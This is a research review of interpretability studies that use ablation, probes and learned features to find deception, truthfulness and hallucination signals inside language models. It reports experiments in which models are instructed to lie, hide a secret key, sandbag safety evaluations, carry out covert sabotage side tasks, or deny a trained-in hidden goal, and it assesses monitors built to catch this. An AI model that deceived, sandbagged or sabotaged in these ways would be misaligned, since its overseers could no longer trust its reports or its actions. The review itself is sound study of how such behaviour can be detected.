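Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the residual stream (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so a smaller disturbance doesn't explain why it flipped fewer answers. The gap in flipped answers was narrower on statements not used to rank the features, where removing features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and removing an equal number of other features aligned with the probe flipped 8.5%.

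The first row changes how to interpret the study's title. The researchers chose those 16 features by training a sparse set of weights to reproduce the probe's score from the features' actual contributions, f<sub>i</sub>(w·d<sub>i</sub>). Removing the 16 features flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's entire direction, which flipped 18.1%. The probe was therefore a good guide to what the model used, once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was. Ranking features by alignment alone is the same mistake as ranking unstandardised units by weight.

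It is less clear that the features relate to deception. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign of consistent control over the output. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so the rates were 12% and 4%, a much smaller imbalance than in the raw counts. The model had also been told to answer incorrectly, which should have put its accuracy close to 0%, but its accuracy before the intervention was 40%. The features may control a general tendency to say "True". Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False", but that would also be so if the model always said "False". The researchers acknowledge that they studied mainly one model and one layer, and that their results don't establish a general mechanism for deception.

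They did not decompose a logistic probe because the features with the largest weights changed with the penalty, even though training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. The top 30 features under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with the top 30 under no penalty.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a sharper separation between the features a probe uses and those the model uses in Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model. Removing learned features that contributed to a probe but not to the model's output never flipped the output for any of the four concepts tested. The truthfulness result is weak evidence because the probe was only 55.2% accurate at the layer used.

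### Seven rankings tested by removal

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used ablation to compare seven ways of ranking units by their general importance to a language model. Each unit was a row of a weight matrix, which produces one output coordinate. They set either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked 30% of rows to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A good ranking should put the rows that the model can do without at the bottom.

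The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the Jaccard index between the set a method chose using 8 texts and the set it chose using 128.

| Ranking | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | – |
| Size of weights | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | – |
| Weights times typical input (Wanda) | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.98 |
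| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.93 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 0.76 |
| Last two combined | 66 | 1,540,000 | 0.73 |

The last three rankings use attribution, and they were far better than the others at finding dispensable rows. This is partly expected because attribution estimates a unit's effect on the output, which is also what the test measures. Even the best ranking led to the removal of rows that mattered. Removing rows by the combined ranking lowered average accuracy on eight standard tasks from 0.67 to 0.39, while a ruined model scores about 0.28.

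The figures for the highest-ranked rows are much less useful. The model chooses among about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Every figure in that column is worse than that, and differences between models this badly damaged are weak evidence about the rankings. The researchers' main score is the difference between the two columns, so it has the same problem.

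Stability was a poor predictor of which rankings worked. The two most stable methods chose nearly the same rows from 8 texts as from 128, but removing the rows they ranked as unimportant destroyed the model's performance. A method can be highly repeatable because it measures something simple, such as average activation, that has little to do with which rows the network depends on. None of the seven methods is a probe for a concept, so the result doesn't show that stable concept units are usually unused.

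In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests after zeroing either rows chosen by relevance propagation or random rows from the same layers. The refusal rate was 46 to 77 percentage points higher with the chosen rows zeroed than with the random ones zeroed. The researchers drew only three random sets per category of request, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Integrated gradients also worked, although its top 1% of rows overlapped little with those from relevance propagation (Jaccard index 0.03 to 0.06). They therefore claim that the chosen rows are sufficient for the effect, not that they are necessary or unique.

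### Compensation inside the network

A network can compensate for an ablation while it is processing the same text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated single attention heads, the separate parts of an attention block, and found that later components often made up for some of the loss. The amount of compensation varied between heads and was noisy.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises the known ways a network compensates for an ablation. Backup attention heads can become active when the heads that normally do a job are missing. Some MLP neurons normally cancel part of an earlier component's output, and when that output disappears, they cancel less. The network also rescales the residual stream before each block, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. All of these can make a unit that the network uses look unimportant. One remedy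 is to ablate the selected units, then look for other units whose ablation now does more damage than before.

Information can also survive the removal of a probe's entire direction. A researcher removes the direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weight vector. If the probe used standardised activations, the researcher must first divide each weight by that unit's standard deviation, or the ablation will remove a different direction from the one the probe used. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that even the correct ablation does not test whether the network needs the information. In the pretrained models it studied, the quantity the probe had detected survived the ablation. Training a new probe on the altered activations shows whether the concept is still readable.

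### Concepts that return after retraining

Retraining lets a network rebuild what an ablation removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked neurons by mean difference for the concept of location names and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, F1 on the labelling task fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915.

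Before the ablation, the neurons most associated with locations were mainly in the last layers, but after retraining they were mainly in earlier ones. Some neurons combined old and new concepts. For example, one that had been active on "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also became active on "Maltese" and "Damascus".

The recovery is clear, but the initial drop is weak evidence that the selected neurons were special. In DistilGPT2, removing them lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues say they expected this, because random neurons are unlikely to capture coherent concepts. But if the task most needed the selected neurons, removing them should have done more damage than removing random ones. Lo and colleagues did not match the random sets by layer, which may explain the result. At most 1% of the selected neurons in DistilGPT2 came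 from the lowest layer, on which all the other layers depend, while random selection removed about half of that layer. In DistilBERT, about 12% of the selected neurons came from the lowest layer, which may be why removing them did such severe damage.

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) repeated the cycle of removal and retraining ten times for the concept of deception in DistilGPT-2, a model with only 82 million parameters. The data were 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Each cycle removed up to 50 sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on the false statements, then trained the model for five passes on false statements alone. A score based on the features' activations fell after each removal and recovered during training. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5 over the ten cycles.

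Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its general language ability. The experiment can't establish this without further controls. Training on false statements teaches the model to produce them, so the score might recover no matter which features were removed. Kapelko acknowledges that removing random features would have made the evidence stronger. Most of the rise in perplexity happened during training, so it may come from repeated training on a narrow dataset. Running the ten cycles of training without removing any features would show how much of the rise comes from training alone.

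In both studies, the recovery shows that a network can relearn the concept with other units. It doesn't show that the original network used those units, or that it didn't use the removed ones.

### What null and positive results show

If ablating the selected units changes nothing, the network may not use them, or it may have duplicates or compensate for the loss. Blicharz and Grunwald's test on BERT's activations shows that a null result can mislead. For five of the six text generators, replacing the selected units with averages harmed the dense probe hardly more than replacing random units, but patching the selected units changed far more predictions than patching random ones. The probe could therefore do without units that still influenced its predictions.

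A null result is stronger evidence if the same intervention changes the output when applied to units already known to matter, because this shows that the test could have detected an effect. It is also stronger if the researcher has removed the selected units along with the units correlated with them, and a newly trained probe can no longer detect the concept. The researcher can then conclude that the network doesn't need that information for this output on these texts, though it might still use it elsewhere.

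A positive result is most convincing when changing the units affects only what they are supposed to encode. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example from a network trained on Sudoku. The researchers used 1,000 boards on which two empty cells each had only one possible digit, and mean-ablated the neurons associated with the cell the network was about to fill. The logit of that cell's correct digit fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. The second cell controls for general damage because it is on the same board in the same run. A deception study could similarly give a model two questions and instruct it to lie about only one.

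Even a specific effect doesn't prove that the network normally produces its output that way. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites research by Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed behaviour through a dormant pathway, one that does not normally carry the concept. Suppose unit A is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers ignore it. Unit B strongly affects the output but is always 0. Patching along the diagonal direction between them, from a text where A is +1 into one where A is −1, adds 1 to both units, so B changes the output even though it carries no information about the concept. Patching each unit separately avoids this, because B is 0 on both texts and stays 0. In this respect, tests on raw units are easier to interpret than tests on directions that mix them.

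## Searches for deception in hidden units

Researchers need examples labelled honest or deceptive to select or test deception units. They label these examples in very different ways, so two "deception probes" may detect quite different things.

### What the labels measure

A false statement is not always a lie, because the model may believe it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing they are false. This leaves out statements that are true but misleading, and it does not require any intent to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

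- The conversation clearly shows that something is true, for example in the output of a software tool.
- The model gives one answer to a neutral question and contradicts it under pressure.
- The model must have learned the belief in training, for example because researchers trained it to pursue a hidden goal.

A falsehood is contextual if a reader can identify it from the conversation alone, and introspective if labeling it also requires knowledge about the model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same labels work for every model.

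Each common label has its own confounders, meaning other differences that could separate the two classes.

| Label | Typical positive example | What else may separate the classes |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Tokyo is in Spain" | Unexpected wording |
| Instructed lying | A wrong answer after an instruction to lie | The instruction itself |
| Role-play | The model plays a dishonest car salesman | The character's style |
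| Keeping a secret | The model will not reveal a password | Words such as "hidden", or refusing in general |
| Unprompted deception | A trading agent hides its use of inside information | The topic of wrongdoing |

Instructed lying is the easiest kind of deception to produce, but models do not always comply. Long, Fu and colleagues told seven open models to judge factual statements incorrectly in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 still judged 92% of them correctly. A researcher who labelled Mistral's answers to these statements as lies based on the instruction alone would mislabel nearly all of them.

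The instruction itself also affects the activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* used Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In its dataset of instructed lies, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct, because the model failed to lie. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for successful lies and 0.999 for failed ones. As the paper acknowledges, the probe evidently detected that the model had been prompted to deceive. That could be useful in a monitor, but the units with the largest weights in such a probe may encode the instruction rather than lying.

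Using the same text for both classes doesn't solve this problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which the model's reply is always the same factual sentence. Only the system prompt changes, telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't use whether the sentence turns out to be true. Whatever the probe learns must then come from the prompt. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this as the intent to deceive, but it might also be a simpler trace of the prompt's wording.

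### How well dense probes do

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported the best-known results in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained dense probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple examples, either contrasting instructions or short role-plays. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

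The researchers consider this too weak for a robust defence, and they note that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than the intent to deceive. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if deception is rare. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, the probe would raise about ten false alarms for each deceptive response it caught.

A dense probe's score roughly limits how well a probe on selected units can do. A probe on ten units is a dense probe with every other weight set to zero, so it can't fit the training examples better than the best dense probe. It may do better on new examples if the discarded units carried noise or cues that existed only in the training data. A dense score near 1 doesn't show how many units are necessary, and it makes sets of units hard to compare because many may score nearly as well.

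### Many directions that separate the classes

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested how much of the signal remains after removing the direction a probe uses. They asked models to argue for the right or wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, and labelled the arguments for wrong answers deceptive. The abstract mentions Llama models, but the methods section lists only six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two that DeepSeek adapted for reasoning. Probe accuracy was close to chance on the smallest models, which have 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% on the larger standard models, and over 90% on the larger reasoning model.

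The researchers then used iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear probe with weight vector w.
2. Remove the probe's direction by replacing every activation vector x with x − (w·x / ‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until probes do no better than chance.

By this count, about 20 directions encode deception in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and nearly 100 in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models.

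Such redundancy makes it hard to claim that a few particular units encode deception, even if they predict it. If a new probe still works after the 20 directions used by successive probes are removed, one would probably also work after ten units are removed. The next-best ten units might then predict deception about as well as the first ten.

However, the number of rounds can be much larger than the number of separate signals. A probe trained on limited data only approximates the true direction, so removing the probe's direction leaves part of the signal behind. Suppose the whole signal lies along one direction, and each new probe's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with what remains of it. Each round removes 9% of the remaining signal's squared length. After 20 rounds, the signal still has 39% of its original length, and counting rounds would give at least 20 deception directions instead of one.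 The next-best comparison described earlier tests a claim about units more directly.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also concludes that no single direction represents deception, partly because a probe on the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe on five components reached 0.91 to 0.99. This argument is weak because the first principal component need not be the direction that best separates the classes. An ordinary linear probe, which also uses a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

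The same paper found no statistically significant deception components. Its test compared the variance of the differences between activations under the two prompts with the variance of the same differences after random sign flips. Flipping a vector's sign leaves it on the same line, so the variance hardly changes and the test was very unlikely to find any components. Better evidence that deception is represented along several directions comes from probes that are trained on one kind of deception and fail on others.

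### Truth neurons

The closest thing to a direct search for units is *Truth Neurons*, in which Li and colleagues looked for truthfulness instead of deception. They used the 790 questions of TruthfulQA and showed a model one correct and one incorrect answer to each, labelled A and B in random order. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. For each neuron in the MLP and attention blocks, they then used integrated gradients to compute

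D<sub>j</sub> = A<sub>j</sub>(correct) − A<sub>j</sub>(incorrect)

where A<sub>j</sub>(correct) is the neuron's attribution for the probability of the correct letter and A<sub>j</sub>(incorrect) its attribution for the other letter. They kept neurons whose attribution stood out on at least 40% of the questions and whose average D<sub>j</sub> was significantly above zero, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of neurons. To avoid selection bias, they selected neurons on one half of the dataset and ran the statistical tests on the other half.

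They then set the chosen neurons to zero and, in a separate test, did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table shows the accuracy on TruthfulQA, where guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | No change | Random neurons | Truth neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |
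| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% |

In five of the six models, the selected neurons clearly affect the answers. Zeroing only 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. OLMo-2-7B was close to guessing before any neurons were zeroed, so its drop of 1.4 points means little. The researchers report this drop as significant, but their ten repetitions differed only in the order of the answers, so the test doesn't account for variation between questions.

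It is less clear that the neurons encode truth. Accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Nemo and OLMo-2-13B fell to about 50%, as it would if the models could no longer compare two options or match an answer to its letter. The other benchmarks on which scores fell were also multiple-choice tests, so neurons that handle the format could explain those results too. Llama-3.1-8B provides the best evidence for truth neurons. Its accuracy fell well below chance, which suggests that it had shifted towards the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA offers as wrong answers.

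The random neurons were also a weak control, since the researchers drew them uniformly, without matching them by layer or typical activation. They set one selection threshold by hand for each model and noted that a strict threshold left too few neurons to have much effect, so the size of the effect depended partly on that choice. If the neurons do support truthful answers, zeroing them would make the model answer incorrectly without necessarily making it lie.

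### Features for keeping a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, searched for learned features instead of raw units. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used existing transcoders for Qwen3-4B. In each of 100 prompts, they gave the model a random key, said it had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted an answer as deceptive unless it revealed the key.

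The researchers began with words such as "private" and "confidential" and manually traced the connections from one feature to the next until they reached the output. They listed 112 features that reversed the model's behaviour when changed. They then took the ten that appeared on the most prompts and multiplied their activations by either 6 or −4.

The negative change made the model reveal the key on every prompt where it had previously withheld it, and the positive change made it withhold the key on 21% of the prompts where it had previously revealed it. Both effects were larger than those of 100 groups of ten features drawn from the rest of the list. Two features, which the researchers call "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", were enough to produce the full negative effect. Pairs of the other eight features averaged 45.8%.

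These controls show that the ten features have more influence than others on the list. Because every control group came from that same list, the controls don't test whether the listed features have more influence than unrelated ones. The researchers also ranked and tested the features on the same 100 prompts, so selection bias may have increased the gap.

Strengthening the features also made the model reveal the key on half of the prompts where it had withheld the key, which is hard to reconcile with the features encoding deception. The 21% in the other direction may include damaged output, because any output without the key counts as deceptive, even nonsense.

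The reported p-values, all below 0.001, are also lower than can be obtained by counting how many controls give a result at least as extreme. With 28 control pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/29, or about 0.034, and with 100 groups it is about 0.01. Smaller values require an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Finally, a model can withhold a password on instruction without saying anything false, so the features may represent confidentiality, which a well-behaved assistant also needs.

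Long and colleagues found features that track a deceptive instruction more generally. In Llama-3.1-8B, average SAE features were similar under truthful and neutral prompts but changed sharply around layers 10 to 15 under deceptive ones. The truthful prompt also adds words to the neutral one, so extra wording alone does not explain the difference. But the features could represent the instruction to be dishonest, or the task of reversing an answer.

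### Transfer to other kinds of deception

A set of units that encodes deception should also detect kinds of deception that the researcher did not use to select it. Dense probes often fail this test. An independent check used three datasets from the Llama-3.3-70B study, covering role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance, on five smaller models (Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B). Probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 across the 30 transfers to another dataset. Probes trained on role-play and tested on underperformance scored between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models. The smaller models read text that Llama-3.3-70B had written, so these results do not show how well probes detect a small model's own lies.

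An AUROC of 0.2 means that the ranking is largely reversed, not that the probe has found nothing. Suppose deceptive answers are longer than honest ones in role-play but shorter in a multiple-choice test. A probe that had learned to detect length from the role-play answers would rank the test answers backwards. Reversing its scores would turn 0.2 into 0.8, but knowing to do this would require labels from the new dataset.

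The transfers in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* show the same pattern. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, followed by the AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model. "Contradicted belief" means that the model's answer contradicts its separately estimated belief.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted belief |
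|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.998 / 1.00 | 0.512 / 0.460 | 0.215 / 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.982 / 1.00 | 0.854 / 0.222 |
| Contradicted belief | 0.327 / 0.402 | 0.488 / 0.502 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The smaller model's role-play probe is a partial exception because it transfers well to contradicted beliefs, but the larger model's does not. Probes retrained at the best layer for the target dataset did no better on average in the two largest models, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

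Natarajan and colleagues studied which choices make one deception probe better than another. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts in the replies, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC between probes, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the choice of prompts accounted for 71.0%.

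The prompt accounts for 70.6% of the variation in scores between probes, not 70.6% of any one probe's score. This share depends on which options the researchers compared. They tried only three layers on Gemma, all from the middle and later parts of the network, but a wide range of prompts. Comparing a few similar prompts across every layer would probably have given the prompts a much smaller share.

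The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, but only 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Its average over ten datasets was 0.689. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this overestimates performance because the researchers chose the prompts after seeing the scores. The best of 16 prompts on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so some prompts do suit particular kinds of deception. In one example, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, while a probe trained on overt lies did not.

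More complex probes don't solve the problem by themselves. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared seven kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most of them trained on 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. A logistic probe at the deeper of two layers scored 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, but 0.13 when the model denied having dangerous knowledge. A probe that also used products of pairs of activations scored 0.67 and 0.12 on the same tests. No type of lie was the best training data for every test, and a mixture of all three types was never the best.

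The researchers also compared raw activations and SAE features at the same layer of Gemma-2-27B. Averaged over the four tests, logistic probes scored 0.50 on the raw activations and 0.48 on the features, which shows that changing from units to learned features is not enough to make a probe transfer. The feature probes used all 131,072 features, so the result does not show how well a small selected set would do.

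### Choosing the parts that transfer

A dense probe may fail on new data because it gives weight to the wrong parts of the activations, even if useful parts are available. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play and tested them on the underperformance data and two versions of the insider-trading task. The dense probe scored 0.606 on the underperformance data, 0.706 on the insider-trading version where the model writes a report, and 0.874 on the version where it answers a follow-up question.

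They then replaced the activations with the first 100 principal components of the role-play data and selected components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on the target data. The probe itself was still trained only on the role-play data. AUROC rose to 0.832 on the underperformance data with about 14 components, and to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports with about 15. A probe trained on the target data scored only slightly higher, at 0.869 and 0.936.

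Ranking components by their weights in the role-play probe did not find these sets. Probes on the top-ranked components transferred about as well as probes on all the dimensions. Recursive feature elimination (RFE) might have the same problem, though Yoo and Skapars did not test it. RFE retrains the probe on role-play after each removal, which can't show which cues will be useful on a different kind of deception.

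The selection used labels from the target data, so it shows that a good set of components exists but not that a researcher could find it in advance. Yoo and Skapars also tried selecting components without those labels. They had a language model describe the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component and rate how well the contrast would apply in other settings. The 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on the underperformance data. Each component is a mixture of all the layer's units, so even a set of 8 to 15 components does not narrow the search to a few neurons.

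### Why newer results are better

Probes can do much better with more varied training data, although other things usually change at the same time. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested a probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on eight writing styles, including those of a pirate and a robot, and its average AUROC fell to 0.485. A probe also trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. The paper attributes the collapse to narrow training data, but the second experiment also read layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged about 0.92, so most of the apparent recovery came with the change of layer rather than the extra data.

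Hollinsworth and colleagues published the most favourable results in October 2026. They collected 163,016 labelled conversations from 28 sources and trained probes on nine open models from the Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 families. They used both linear probes averaged over layers and larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

To test whether probes could detect sabotage, researchers gave agents a normal task and secretly instructed some of them to complete a harmful or unauthorised side task as well. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions. The probes' lead was larger when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage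 points more of the later steps in sabotage runs than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

Detecting the secret instruction would not have been enough to achieve these scores, because the harmless examples included the early steps of the sabotage runs, when the instruction was already in the agent's prompt but the agent had not yet begun the side task. This is an important improvement on datasets in which the prompt alone separates the classes.

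The researchers also tested lies that can't be detected from the text alone, using versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two versions could deny the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully, and a probe separated the two denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Probes were also used to distinguish a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of other goals. They scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other three.

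However, a much simpler method did as well on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, compared with 0.908 for one of the larger probes. In another test, probes detected false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions without being instructed to lie. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

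At least four differences from the earlier studies could explain the better results:

- **More data.** Scores on SHADE-Arena kept rising up to about 153,000 training examples, while Moustafa and colleagues used 1,000. But every smaller sample still drew on all 28 sources, so this experiment measures the effect of quantity, not variety.
- **Larger models.** All the probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. This might explain part of the independent check's poor result, but not the failures on the larger Gemma 3 models.
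- **A common format.** After each agent step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Most of the training data had a similar follow-up question, so training and test looked more alike. A follow-up question is not enough alone, since Moustafa and colleagues tried one and still scored between 0.12 and 0.55 on Mistral.
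- **Larger probes.** On Kimi K3, the two probes that combined many layers and tokens scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the linear ones. On the other large models, all four kinds scored within 0.05 of one another, so linear probes were usually sufficient.

The most likely explanation is a combination of varied data, which makes dataset-specific cues less useful, and a common format, which removes many of them. Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same probe with whole sources left out, both with and without the follow-up question. A search for units could use the same design. It could select units using all but one kind of deception, test them on the remaining kind, and compare them with random sets of units from the same layers.

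Hollinsworth and colleagues did not try to find individual units. The searches for neurons and features described above all used open-weight models, because outside researchers need access to a model's activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues used closed models such as Claude and GPT only as judges or text monitors. The developers of closed models could search them for deception units, but it is uncertain whether any developer has published such a search for a leading closed model.

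## Hallucination neurons: a claim and its re-examinations

In December 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University claimed in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether its answers are wrong. They also claimed that these neurons affect how readily the model goes along with a user and form during pretraining. By September 2026, at least four other teams had tested some of these claims. They mostly confirmed that a few neurons predict errors, but found that many other neurons do too and that the same few don't predict errors on every kind of question.

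### How the study chose its neurons

The researchers had each model answer questions from TriviaQA ten times each, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions the model got right every time and 1,000 it got wrong every time without declining to answer. This removes lucky guesses and occasional slips. But the questions a model always gets right probably concern better-known things, so neurons that respond to obscure names could also separate the two groups.

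GPT-4o, another language model, then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is". For every neuron j at every token, the researchers computed the contribution

c<sub>j</sub> = |z<sub>j</sub>| · ‖w<sub>j</sub>‖ / ‖h‖

where z<sub>j</sub> is the neuron's activation, w<sub>j</sub> the vector through which it writes to the residual stream, and h the MLP's whole output at that token. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a write vector of length 0.5, in an MLP whose output has length 20, contributes 0.05. This measure, called CETT, gives a low score to a very active neuron that writes almost nothing.

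The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens, so each response gave two rows of data. They labeled a row positive only if it came from the answer tokens of a wrong answer. A neuron that contributes to every answer, or to every part of a response, should therefore get little weight.

They fitted an L1-penalized probe to all the neurons and called those with positive weights H-Neurons. To set the penalty strength, they added the probe's accuracy on held-out responses to the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed, and picked the strength with the highest total. Because they chose the neurons partly by TriviaQA accuracy under suppression, a good score on that test is not independent evidence that suppressing the neurons is harmless.

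### Scores against random neurons

The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA alone, then tested it on TriviaQA, general questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and their own NonExist set, which asks about invented things such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". They used one response per question and equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing scores 50%. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy with H-Neurons, followed by the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons.

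| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small (24B) | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
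| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

H-Neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by more than ten points. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on NonExist, although the researchers describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings. In that model, two neurons in 100,000 is only about nine neurons.

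This is good evidence that the selection works, especially since the probe saw no biomedical questions in training. It is weaker evidence that these neurons are special, because the random sets matched the H-Neurons in number but not necessarily in layer, and the researchers did not look for the next-best set. NonExist may also be an easier test than it seems. No answer about an invented medicine can be right, so the "faithful" responses were presumably refusals, and a probe could score well by telling refusals from answers.

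### Scaling the neurons up and down

The researchers suspected that a wrong answer is one symptom of "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the activation of every H-Neuron by a constant between 0 and 3 while the model answered, and measured how often it complied in four situations:

- The question rests on a false premise, such as that cats have feathers.
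- The prompt contains false information that contradicts what the model knows.
- The user responds to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- The user asks for something harmful, with added text meant to get around the model's safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the multiplier in all four. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit, raising the multiplier from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones. The rise was not always steady. For example, Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubting users less often at high multipliers than at moderate ones.

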